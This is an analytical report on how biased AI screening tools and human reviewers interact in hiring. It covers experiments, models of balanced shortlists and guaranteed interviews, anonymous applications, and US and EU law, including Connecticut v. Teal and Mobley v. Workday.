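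Participants made their first choice without advice. In the next three rounds, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI model but that the researchers had set. Neutral recommendations included one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and none from the other. Moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates about as often as real embedding models had, or favoured non-white candidates equally often.

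Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose both members of one group and one member of the other. The table shows how often the white candidates got two of the three places.

| Advice | High-paid jobs: advice favoured white | High-paid jobs: people did | Low-paid jobs: advice favoured white | Low-paid jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
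| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People copied moderately biased advice almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. When the advice was severely biased, they resisted it only slightly, following it 85% to 91% of the time.

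Even participants who always followed the advice had to give the third place to a non-white candidate, so the 90% figure is not the share of chosen candidates who were white. For high-paid jobs, when the advice severely favored white candidates, participants chose each white candidate about 95% of the time and each non-white candidate about 55% of the time. These rates give an impact ratio of 0.58, and the lowest possible in this task was 0.50.

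### What weakened the influence of the advice

Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, a type of test employers often use in bias training. It measured how quickly they paired racial groups with words or pictures for high and low status. Participants who took the test first made less stereotyped choices, by about 13 percentage points. For example, they chose Black candidates more often for high-paid jobs.

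The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which is more than the data support. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The 13-point figure also combines rounds with and without advice, so it does not show that people relied less on the model. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

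People who called the advice unimportant were only partly protected from its influence. Compared with having no advice, severe advice that matched common stereotypes changed their choices by an average of 4 points, while equally severe advice that went against stereotypes changed them by 49 points. They may have noticed only the kind of bias they expected. However, they gave their opinion of the advice after the task, so some may have called it unimportant because they had already decided against it.

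### Would recruiters do the same?

Most participants were not professional recruiters. Self-reported hiring experience made no measurable difference, but a question with three possible answers is a crude way to identify expertise. Nobody's job depended on the choices. The researchers excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate.

The design also made the advice easy to follow. The four main candidates were equally qualified and there were only three places, so a recommendation could decide who was left out. A recruiter who sees that the model has not recommended a clearly stronger applicant may overrule it. But a recruiter with 2,404 applications has far less than a minute for each and may depend on the ranking more than these participants did.

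The bias that reviewers pass on when they follow a model's advice depends on the model. The moderately biased advice in this experiment came from embedding models that gave white applicants roughly 60% to 85% of the places, in a test where non-white applicants' resumes named racial organisations and white applicants' resumes did not. Most newer chat models show much smaller gaps in name-swap tests, often in the opposite direction, so copying their advice would do less harm to Black applicants than this experiment suggests.

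The result fits the experiment by Avery and colleagues, in which men's advantage shrank when evaluators saw a commercial tool's scores. People seem to move towards a score whether it widens or narrows a gap, so human review is a weak safeguard when the reviewer sees the score first. An employer could have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the score, but this experiment did not test that.

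Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies requiring human involvement do not address this influence. Its evidence supports that criticism when reviewers simply approve or change a list, but is less informative about reviewers who have time, independent information and a duty to give reasons.

### How a balanced shortlist becomes unbalanced

A rule about the shortlist does not depend on a reviewer noticing bias. An *equal-selection constraint* requires the shortlist to contain equal numbers from each group, whatever the applicant pool. Parasurama and Ipeirotis studied what happens when a hiring manager then chooses from that list. Their model has four steps:

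1. A screening tool scores every applicant. Men's and women's scores have the same bell-shaped distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. The employer sets separate cutoffs so that equal numbers of men and women pass. If fewer women apply, the women's cutoff has to be lower.
3. A manager gives everyone on the shortlist a second score, which has the same distribution among all male applicants as among all female applicants.
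4. The manager hires everyone above a single bar, whatever their sex.

The result depends on the correlation between the two scores, $\theta$. It is 0 if the tool and the manager value unrelated things, and 1 if they rank everyone identically. For either sex,

$$\text{average manager's score on the shortlist} = \theta \times \text{average screening score on the shortlist}$$

Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, and the shortlist has 60 of each. The tool passes the top 8.6% of men but the top 20% of women, so the men on the list have an average screening score of 1.83 and the women 1.40. The manager then hires the 20 people with the highest second scores:

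| Correlation | Men's average manager's score | Women's average manager's score | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.60 | about 11 | about 9 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 1.40 | 14 | 6 |

If the screening score is uncorrelated with the manager's assessment, a lower score is no disadvantage with the manager, so the men and women on the shortlist have equal chances of being hired and the hires are balanced.

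With perfect correlation, the manager hires the 20 applicants whom the tool ranked highest. These are 14 men and 6 women, the same proportions as in the applicant pool, and all of them would have made an ordinary shortlist. The additional women get interviews but no jobs. (The rule would still help if the manager hired nearly everyone on the list, but that is rare.)

In the middle row, women pass the interview at about 0.75 times the men's rate, although the manager applies the same standard to everyone. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that people who mistake this gap for bias could lose trust in the policy.

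### Estimates from eight technology firms

To estimate the correlation in practice, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used the eight technology firms' records, which cover about 799,000 applicants to 3,608 job postings. The records show who passed each stage but contain no scores, so the researchers trained two language models and used their predictions as scores. One model predicted from resumes and job details who would pass screening, and the other predicted who would pass the first interview. The researchers reweighted the interviewees to account for rejected applicants, who had no interview results.

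The average correlation was 0.43. The researchers then simulated an equal-selection constraint for postings where women were a minority of applicants. "Finalists" are people who pass the first interview.

| Jobs | Correlation | Women among applicants | On the shortlist | Among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
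| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Customer service and accounts | 0.44 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

Without the constraint, women's share would have stayed at 31% at every stage. The rule therefore raises women's share of hires by about half as much as one would expect from the shortlist.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis attribute differences between types of job mainly to the correlation, but the table better supports a simpler explanation, the share of applicants who are women. Engineering and customer service have almost the same correlation, but far fewer women apply for engineering jobs, so the women's cutoff has to drop further there. Finance and legal work have the same share of women applicants, and women do slightly better in finance even though its correlation is much higher.

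The correlation seems to matter across individual postings. In a regression on 254 postings that controls for the share of women applicants, raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers women's share of finalists by about 6 percentage points. Above roughly 0.58 the fitted curve turns upwards, which the theory does not predict, though the estimates are imprecise.

Whether 41% is a disappointing result depends on the purpose of the rule. Going from 31% of applicants to 41% of finalists means that a woman who applies has about 1.5 times a man's chance of becoming a finalist. In engineering it is 1.9 times. If the aim is equal numbers, the rule falls short. If the aim is an equal chance for equally good applicants, and the screening tool was fair to begin with, the rule overshoots. Parasurama and Ipeirotis defend such policies partly on the ground that women avoid applying for male-dominated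 jobs because they expect discrimination. (Whether an employer may lawfully set different cutoffs by sex is a separate question.)

The finalist shares are simulated, and no firm in the data had applied the rule for this study. The manager's scores are also inferred from resumes, whereas a real manager learns more by interviewing the applicant. That extra information would probably lower the true correlation, and balanced shortlists would then work better than the simulation suggests. They would work worse if managers were biased, or if managers learned that women faced a lower cutoff and started to doubt all the women on the list. The model assumes that managers do not react to the rule.

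There is little evidence from actual use. LinkedIn introduced rankings that give recruiters a more gender-balanced set of candidates, but according to Parasurama and Ipeirotis, it is unclear from LinkedIn's own analyses whether women received more messages or interview requests as a result.

### Choosing people the manager will also rate highly

A screening tool that agrees closely with managers makes a balanced shortlist less effective, although employers may see that agreement as a sign of quality. Such a tool can also add little information to the managers' own assessments. Suppose the tool's score and the manager's score each have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance. Together, they explain 50% of the variation in performance if they are uncorrelated, 35% if their correlation is 0.43, and 25% if they are identical, which is no more than either explains alone.

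Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore recommend a tool that predicts performance accurately but looks for different qualities than the manager does. Training a tool on managers' past decisions makes it match their choices rather than predict performance. Training it on job performance would improve accuracy but would not control how closely it agrees with managers.

They also propose a more direct method called complementary equal selection. In addition to its own screening score, the tool predicts the score the manager will give. It then chooses equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, while keeping the two groups' average predicted manager's scores as close as possible. Suppose two women have similar screening scores. If the women on the list are behind the men on the predicted manager's score, the tool picks the woman the manager is likely to prefer. It could also close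 the difference by picking men whom the manager is likely to score lower, which is harder to defend.

The researchers compared seven screening methods in a simulation that dropped several of the model's assumptions, including that managers are unbiased. The complementary method produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. A rule that matched the shortlist to the applicant pool slightly reduced women's share, because women at these firms had been passing screening at a higher rate than men.

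This test favours the complementary method. The simulated manager used the same predicted scores that the method had balanced, so the test assumed that the tool could predict the manager's judgements perfectly. The real prediction model is much less reliable. Given one interviewee who passed and one who failed, it ranks them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The records also contain no job performance data, so the researchers generated performance scores artificially, with assumed correlations to the other two scores. The finding about quality therefore depends on those assumptions.

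### When a guaranteed interview helps

Many employers use a weaker rule that guarantees interviews to some members of a group. The best known is the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League (NFL) adopted in 2003. It originally required teams hiring a head coach to interview at least one candidate from a racial minority. By 2023, 56% of S&P 500 companies reported a similar policy for senior jobs, according to *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* (Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

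The case for such a rule is strongest when the people drawing up the shortlist undervalue a group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model a committee that does this in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*. According to *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020), the committee in this model sees the true value $w$ of most candidates but only $\beta w$ for members of the undervalued group, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

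Suppose the committee is filling a two-person shortlist, and the two best candidates from the favoured group are worth 10 and 9. The best candidate from the other group is worth 9.5, but with $\beta = 0.8$ the committee rates that person at 7.6 and leaves them out. A rule requiring one candidate from each group raises the total value of the shortlist from 19 to 19.5. If the candidate from the other group were worth 8.5, the rule would lower the total to 18.5.

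In this example, the rule improves the shortlist if the excluded candidate's true value is between 9 and $9/\beta$. That range is 9 to 11.25 when $\beta$ is 0.8, but only 9 to about 9.5 when $\beta$ is 0.95. The rule is therefore more likely to replace a stronger candidate with a weaker one when the bias is small. This is also more likely when the undervalued group has few candidates, because its best candidate is less likely to be outstanding.

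The model leaves out what the interviewer does next. Emelianov and colleagues point out that it only adds up the values of the people invited, so it effectively has one stage. A better shortlist leads to better hires only if the interviewer recognises the undervalued candidate's worth.

Guaranteed interviews can also correct employers' beliefs over time. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a series of firms that learn from earlier hires. If firms underestimate a group, they hire few of its members and never discover the mistake. Komiyama and Noda prove that requiring a finalist from every group ends this persistent underestimation. Compared with the best possible choices under the rule, the total loss from mistakes grows no faster than the square root of the number of firms, so the average loss per firm shrinks towards zero.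 The benefit resembles that of the exploration bonus Li and colleagues tested, and it depends on whether later firms can learn from the results.

### When a guaranteed interview does little or backfires

Farajollahzadeh and colleagues assume an unbiased interviewer who learns each candidate's true value perfectly. The two groups, M and W, are the same size and equally good. The only difference is that applications reveal more about members of M, while interviews reveal more about members of W. If the firm could interview everyone, it would hire equally from both groups.

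But interviews are limited, and the firm invites the people with the best application scores. A high score is stronger evidence of a high true value for a member of M than for a member of W. In the researchers' numerical illustration, the score accounts for 60% of the variation in true value in M and 40% in W. Suppose the firm interviews the top 4% of each group and has jobs for a quarter of the people it interviews. By a rough calculation, about 30% of the interviewees from M get a job, compared with 20% from W, even though nobody is biased.

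The rule requiring equal interviews sometimes has no effect. In the same illustration, a firm that interviews more than about four people per job already invites more people from W than from M, because interviews with people from W are more likely to reveal someone exceptional. It still hires fewer people from W. The technology firms conducted 36 first interviews for every two offers, so the rule might not have changed anything for a firm like that.

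This mechanism may not explain gender gaps at those firms. Parasurama and Ipeirotis found that screening scores correlated with managers' predicted judgements about equally well for men and women, with an average difference of less than 0.01. The mechanism may be more relevant to immigrants with foreign qualifications, whose applications are harder for a screening tool to read.

A rule at one employer can also affect whom other employers interview. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues consider two firms, where every candidate prefers the first. When the first firm adopts the rule, it replaces some borderline candidates from M with borderline candidates from W. The second firm is then less likely to hire those candidates from W, so it interviews the candidates from M whom the first firm dropped.

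The researchers prove that the second firm hires fewer members of W when both firms have few jobs and can interview only as many people as they hire. In some simulations with more interviews, the whole market hires fewer members of W. A borderline candidate can also lose by gaining an interview at a selective firm but missing one at a firm more likely to make an offer. The strongest candidates from both groups benefit because they face weaker competition at the first firm.

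These results depend heavily on whether the number of interview places is fixed. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues contrast their model with what appears to be an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' *Fair Funnels* (2026). In that version, the employer undervalues minority candidates and receives less informative signals about them, but has no fixed number of interviews or jobs. It pays a cost for each candidate and can take everyone worth that cost. An additional interviewee does not displace anyone or change the hiring bar, and rules at the first stage work better than rules at the second. That model may suit a company that hires continuously, but not one with a single vacancy and six interview slots.

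Fershtman and Pavan (2020), in *Soft Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment*, show another way a rule can backfire. In their model, an employer repeatedly chooses between assessing someone already in the pool and searching for more candidates. Adding minority candidates to the pool changes how worthwhile each option is. If minority candidates are harder to assess, adding them can reduce the chance that the employer eventually picks one, even if the employer is unbiased. They suggest making those candidates easier to assess as well as more numerous.

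The NFL's record is consistent with a rule that affects who is interviewed more than who is hired. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite analyses finding that from 2015 to 2022, Black candidates received about a third of head coach interviews but only 8 of 56 jobs. Per interview, they were about a third as likely as other candidates to be hired. Fershtman and Pavan note that the league had three Black head coaches in 2020, as it had in 2003.

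These figures do not show which explanation is right, or how many Black coaches teams would have hired without the rule. They may also include interviews that teams held only to satisfy the rule. Brian Flores, a former head coach of the Miami Dolphins, alleged in a 2022 lawsuit that the New York Giants had interviewed him for a job that was not really open to him. None of these models includes an employer that holds such interviews.

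### Hiding names until the interview

Anonymous applications are meant to remove bias from the first stage of hiring rather than offset it. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans studied a trial in Gothenburg, Sweden, where parts of the local government hid applicants' identities during screening (*Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, 2012). Women and people of non-Western origin both became more likely to get an interview, but only women became more likely to get a job offer.

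Employers learned who the applicants were at the interview, so discrimination could have moved to that stage. The additional interviewees may also have been borderline candidates with less chance of an offer. The figures for interviews and offers alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Gothenburg did not assign the procedure at random, so the reliability of the comparison depends on how similar the participating and non-participating workplaces were.

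*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, a 2015 paper by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon, describes an experiment in which the French public employment service randomly sent participating firms either anonymous or ordinary resumes. Firms that received anonymous resumes became less likely to interview and hire candidates from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods.

The researchers attribute the result to voluntary participation, since the firms that agreed tended to be ones that already treated minority candidates relatively well. When names were visible, such a firm could make allowances for a spell of unemployment or a weak work history if it thought the applicant had faced more obstacles, but without names it judged those facts the same way for everyone. The result therefore does not show what would happen at firms that discriminate against minorities, which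 had less reason to volunteer.

Hiding names from screening software removes any advantage they give as well as any penalty, so it could slightly reduce the chances of Black applicants and women screened by the newer language models that favour them.

Rules that require anonymity can also change how employers assess candidates. Mocanu studied a reform of federal hiring in Brazil that required impartial selection. Federal employers introduced written examinations that assessors marked without knowing candidates' names. They also cut the share of hiring processes that relied only on interviews and other non-written assessments by 25 percentage points relative to state employers hiring for the same occupations. Any change in who was hired could therefore come from the written examinations as well as from the anonymity.

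## At which stage does the law look for discrimination?

Suppose an employer's screening software passes women at 0.70 times the men's rate, but its interviewers favour women enough to balance the final hires. In the United States, a woman rejected at screening can still bring a claim. The Supreme Court established this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a dispute over a written test.

### The written test in *Connecticut v. Teal*

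Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's welfare department had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep those jobs, they first had to pass a written exam, which they failed. The department then chose supervisors from those who had passed, based on seniority, work performance, recommendations and apparently race, according to an account published by the Cato Institute.

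| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed the test | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, out of those who passed | 11 (42%) | 35 (17%) | 2.49 |
| **Promoted, out of all who took it** | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

The test had an adverse impact on Black candidates ($z$ = 3.8), but they had an advantage in the final promotions. The state argued that this "bottom line" defeated the claim. The advantage could have been due to chance ($z$ = 1.7), but the state's argument required only that Black candidates had done no worse overall.

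The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. The majority reasoned that promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had kept out. According to the official summary of the decision, a pass-fail barrier with a disparate impact is enough to start a claim, whatever the final result of the selection process. The examination could still be lawful if the state proved that it was related to the job.

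Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups. Teal had used group statistics to show that the test was suspect, so Powell thought the state should have been able to answer with group statistics for the whole process. He also predicted that employers would drop their tests or hire by quota rather than pay to prove that each test was job-related.

At oral argument in the Supreme Court, a justice asked about a test with a pass mark of 75 for Black candidates and 65 for white candidates, followed by balanced hiring. Using that test would be disparate treatment, and few people would accept balanced hiring as an excuse for it. It is harder to say whether balanced hiring should excuse unequal pass rates on a neutral test when it would not excuse an openly discriminatory test.

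Powell suggested that the ruling might not apply where a test score is only one of several factors and nobody fails on it alone. That could be the case when a recruiter sees a software score beside a resume. Congress narrowed this gap in 1991 by amending Title VII. A claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity, but if the parts of a process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Software usually stores its scores, so their effect should be easier to separate than that of a recruiter's impression. The applicant still has to find out which tool the employer used and obtain the records.

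### How the Uniform Guidelines treat the bottom line

The EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, in 1978. Under the Guidelines, the first test is the outcome of the whole hiring process. If the whole process has adverse impact, the employer should examine each component. Otherwise, the agencies will usually not challenge individual components.

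The Guidelines make two exceptions. Agencies may still act against a component that helps to continue job patterns left by past discrimination, or against a type that courts or agencies have already found unrelated to similar jobs, such as some height requirements. Otherwise, an employer with balanced hires could expect to avoid a federal enforcement case but not a private lawsuit, because the policy only governs which cases the agencies bring. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age.

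The Uniform Guidelines may not last much longer. They were still in effect on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the rest of the executive branch, declared them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists their repeal among the EEOC's plans for the coming year, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposal to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

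Repeal would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule and the agencies' bottom-line policy. It would not affect *Teal* or the 1991 amendment, which only the Supreme Court or Congress can change.

### What Washington has stopped enforcing

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC has since stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan, citing the growing use of AI tools that can contain biases.

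The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion goes further. It argues that the threat of liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, with three changes:

- An employer could defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless a claimant proved otherwise.
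- Claimants would have to show, from the first complaint onwards, that the particular practice caused the gap.
- They would also need evidence of an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The second change would be hardest on people rejected by software, who rarely know what it measured until a court orders the employer or vendor to disclose records.

The opinion does not bind judges or private claimants. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, says it significantly changes the federal position but does not change the statute. Someone with a disparate-impact claim now has to pay for the case or find a lawyer who will take the risk, since the EEOC will not investigate it. The agency can still pursue disparate treatment, which it alleged against iTutorGroup over the company's age limits.

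In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their staff (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports count employees rather than applicants, so they never showed selection rates at any stage of hiring. In October the agency voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026).

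### *Mobley v. Workday* so far

The main private case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that companies using its screening tools rejected him more than 100 times, sometimes within hours of his applying. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has yet decided whether they do.

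Workday was not the employer, so the first dispute was whether it could be liable. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but allowed the case to proceed on the theory that it is an *agent* of its customers. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises her reasoning that employers had plausibly handed over to Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those of disparate impact.

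Under the agent theory, Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet if its software merely applies criteria that the employer chose. The iTutorGroup age limits would count as such criteria. The theory would, however, cover a model that generates its own criteria for a good match.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let people aged 40 and over join the age claim together. To belong to this collective, a person must have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and

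- Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application,
- the result must not have been a recommendation to hire, and
- the employer must have received that result, or Workday must have rejected the application automatically.

All three conditions concern screening. Lin also wrote, quoting an earlier case, that the injury is "the denial of an equal opportunity to compete", so applicants who want the court to stop the practice need not show that they would have got the job. Their qualifications may matter later if they want money. This view of the injury is close to the majority's reasoning in *Teal*.

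Lin also accepted that the claimants could try to prove a net gap across many employers, even if some employers had none. That makes a joint case possible, but pooled figures can hide a gap or create one, as the pymetrics records show. The complaint alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics. Workday told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' products.

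Several rulings followed in 2026:

- **March 6:** Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite.
- **May 29:** A magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data from the claimants, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.
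- **June 22:** Lin allowed claims under California law, since Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, the company can be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are, as the same lawyers explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin dismissed an Asian American claimant's race claim because the claimant had not had permission to add it.
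- **Early July:** Lin refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling immediately, Law360 reported.

These rulings decide which claims may continue and what evidence each side can see. They are not findings about the software.

On September 14 the claimants asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex and disability as well as age. Workday replied on November 10 with two filings (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). One opposes the classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that the customers' recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

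Workday also points out that the claimants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the claimants cite 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024. On those figures, about 92% of applications ended without an offer. If a feature raised that share to 94% for older applicants, nobody could tell from individual accounts. For the same reason, long runs of rejections are weak evidence against Workday.

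The case has no selection rates by age. Workday says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged do not record it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age when identifying members of the collective, and they might also be used to calculate selection rates. Both November disputes are due to be heard on March 9, 2027.

### Laws that audit the tool

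New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known rule that requires selection rates to be calculated for a hiring tool. An employer can rely heavily on such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability, or set a minimum ratio.

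The audit measures the tool's output and leaves out interviews and hires. It can also pool data from several employers that use the same vendor, as BABL AI's audit of pymetrics did. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This cutoff is lenient, so a tool can get a good ratio in the audit and a much lower one at an employer that interviews only the highest scorers.

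Few employers publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether they rely on a tool enough for the law to apply. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has to find the violations first. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

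An older Illinois law on video interviews comes closer to tracking applicants through the process. If an employer relies only on AI analysis of a recorded interview to choose whom to interview in person, it must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who are and are not chosen, and of those it hires. These data would allow a calculation like the one in *Teal*, though only for race. An employer can avoid the reporting duty by having a person take part in the decision, but this may change little if that person follows the software.

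### Laws that reach the wider process

Most newer laws regulate how employers use software and don't require them to publish selection rates.

| Law | What it reaches | Selection rates required? | Is age covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The tool's own results | Yes, by sex and race | No |
| Illinois, video interviews | The step to an in-person interview, and hires | Numbers by race | No |
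| Illinois, Human Rights Act | Recruitment, hiring and later decisions | No | Yes |
| California, civil rights rules | Any employment decision that software makes or assists | No | Yes |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Decisions that software materially influences | No | Duties apply to all applicants |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Discrimination claims involving AI | No | Yes, through state discrimination law |
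| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Design and use of recruitment tools | No fixed measure | Yes, through EU equality law |

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in these decisions. An applicant could challenge a single screening tool under this law, as in *Teal*, but would first need evidence of its effect.

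California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. They don't have to test their tools, but a court can consider whether they did, and how well, when it judges their defence. The rules also treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as that employer's agent, which is the theory Lin accepted in the Workday case.

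In May 2026, Colorado replaced a stricter law with a narrower one. The 2024 act, which had been due to take effect at the end of June 2026, would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, and focuses on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and a chance to ask for human review.

Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, but it does not help an applicant show that a disparity between groups exists.

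Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of recruitment software must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical records and design the software so that people can oversee it. Employers who use the software must tell applicants so and assign competent people to oversee it. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and does not require anyone to compare applicants with hires. EU equality law, which already applies, lets an applicant challenge a single neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

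### Should the law measure each stage or only the hires?

The argument for checking the bottom line is strongest when gaps compound across stages. A regulator that applied the four-fifths rule to each stage separately could pass every stage of a process that fails the rule overall. Separate checks also produce more false alarms. If an employer tests five fair stages at the usual 5% level, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will look biased.

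Powell's concern about cost is also reasonable. Proving that a test predicts job performance takes data that many employers lack, so an employer might replace a useful test with informal judgement that is harder to challenge.

Final hires are often too few to distinguish a disparity from chance. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, screening passes 150 men and 105 women, and the employer hires 10 men and 7 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70 both at screening and at hiring. The gap at screening is clearly significant ($z$ = 3.0), while the gap in hires could easily be due to chance ($z$ = 0.7). An employer could combine the hires from many posts, but would then risk the distortions of pooling.

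Judging employers only by the bottom line creates the unfairness that the majority in *Teal* identified, and it gives an employer whose bottom line is balanced no reason to fix an unjustified test. An employer that keeps counts by group at every stage can calculate the bottom line from them, but the bottom line alone does not show what happened at each stage. Measuring every stage as well as the bottom line therefore takes little more work than measuring the bottom line alone. These measurements do not settle which gaps should be unlawful, and a law could require the counts without making every gap a violation.

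### May an employer use group membership to correct a shortlist?

Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cutoffs for them, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This applies even if an employer wants to lower the cutoff for a disadvantaged group to close a gap at screening. The balanced shortlists that Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated use separate cutoffs for men and women, so a US employer that adopted them would take a serious legal risk. Courts have yet to settle whether a resume score counts as a score on such a test, but even if it does not, choosing people by sex could be disparate treatment.

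Age is an exception under federal law. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age discrimination law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, and the 1991 ban on separate cutoffs does not mention age. Some state laws protect younger workers as well.

Voluntary affirmative action still has a narrow legal basis. In decisions from 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed temporary plans to correct a marked imbalance in jobs that had traditionally excluded a group, if the plans did not unduly harm others. Those decisions still stand, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). But the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on such plans at the end of June 2026, and employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative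 Action Guidelines* (2026). A white or male applicant who sues over such a plan need only meet the same standard of evidence as any other plaintiff, under a unanimous 2025 decision summarised by Sullivan & Cromwell.

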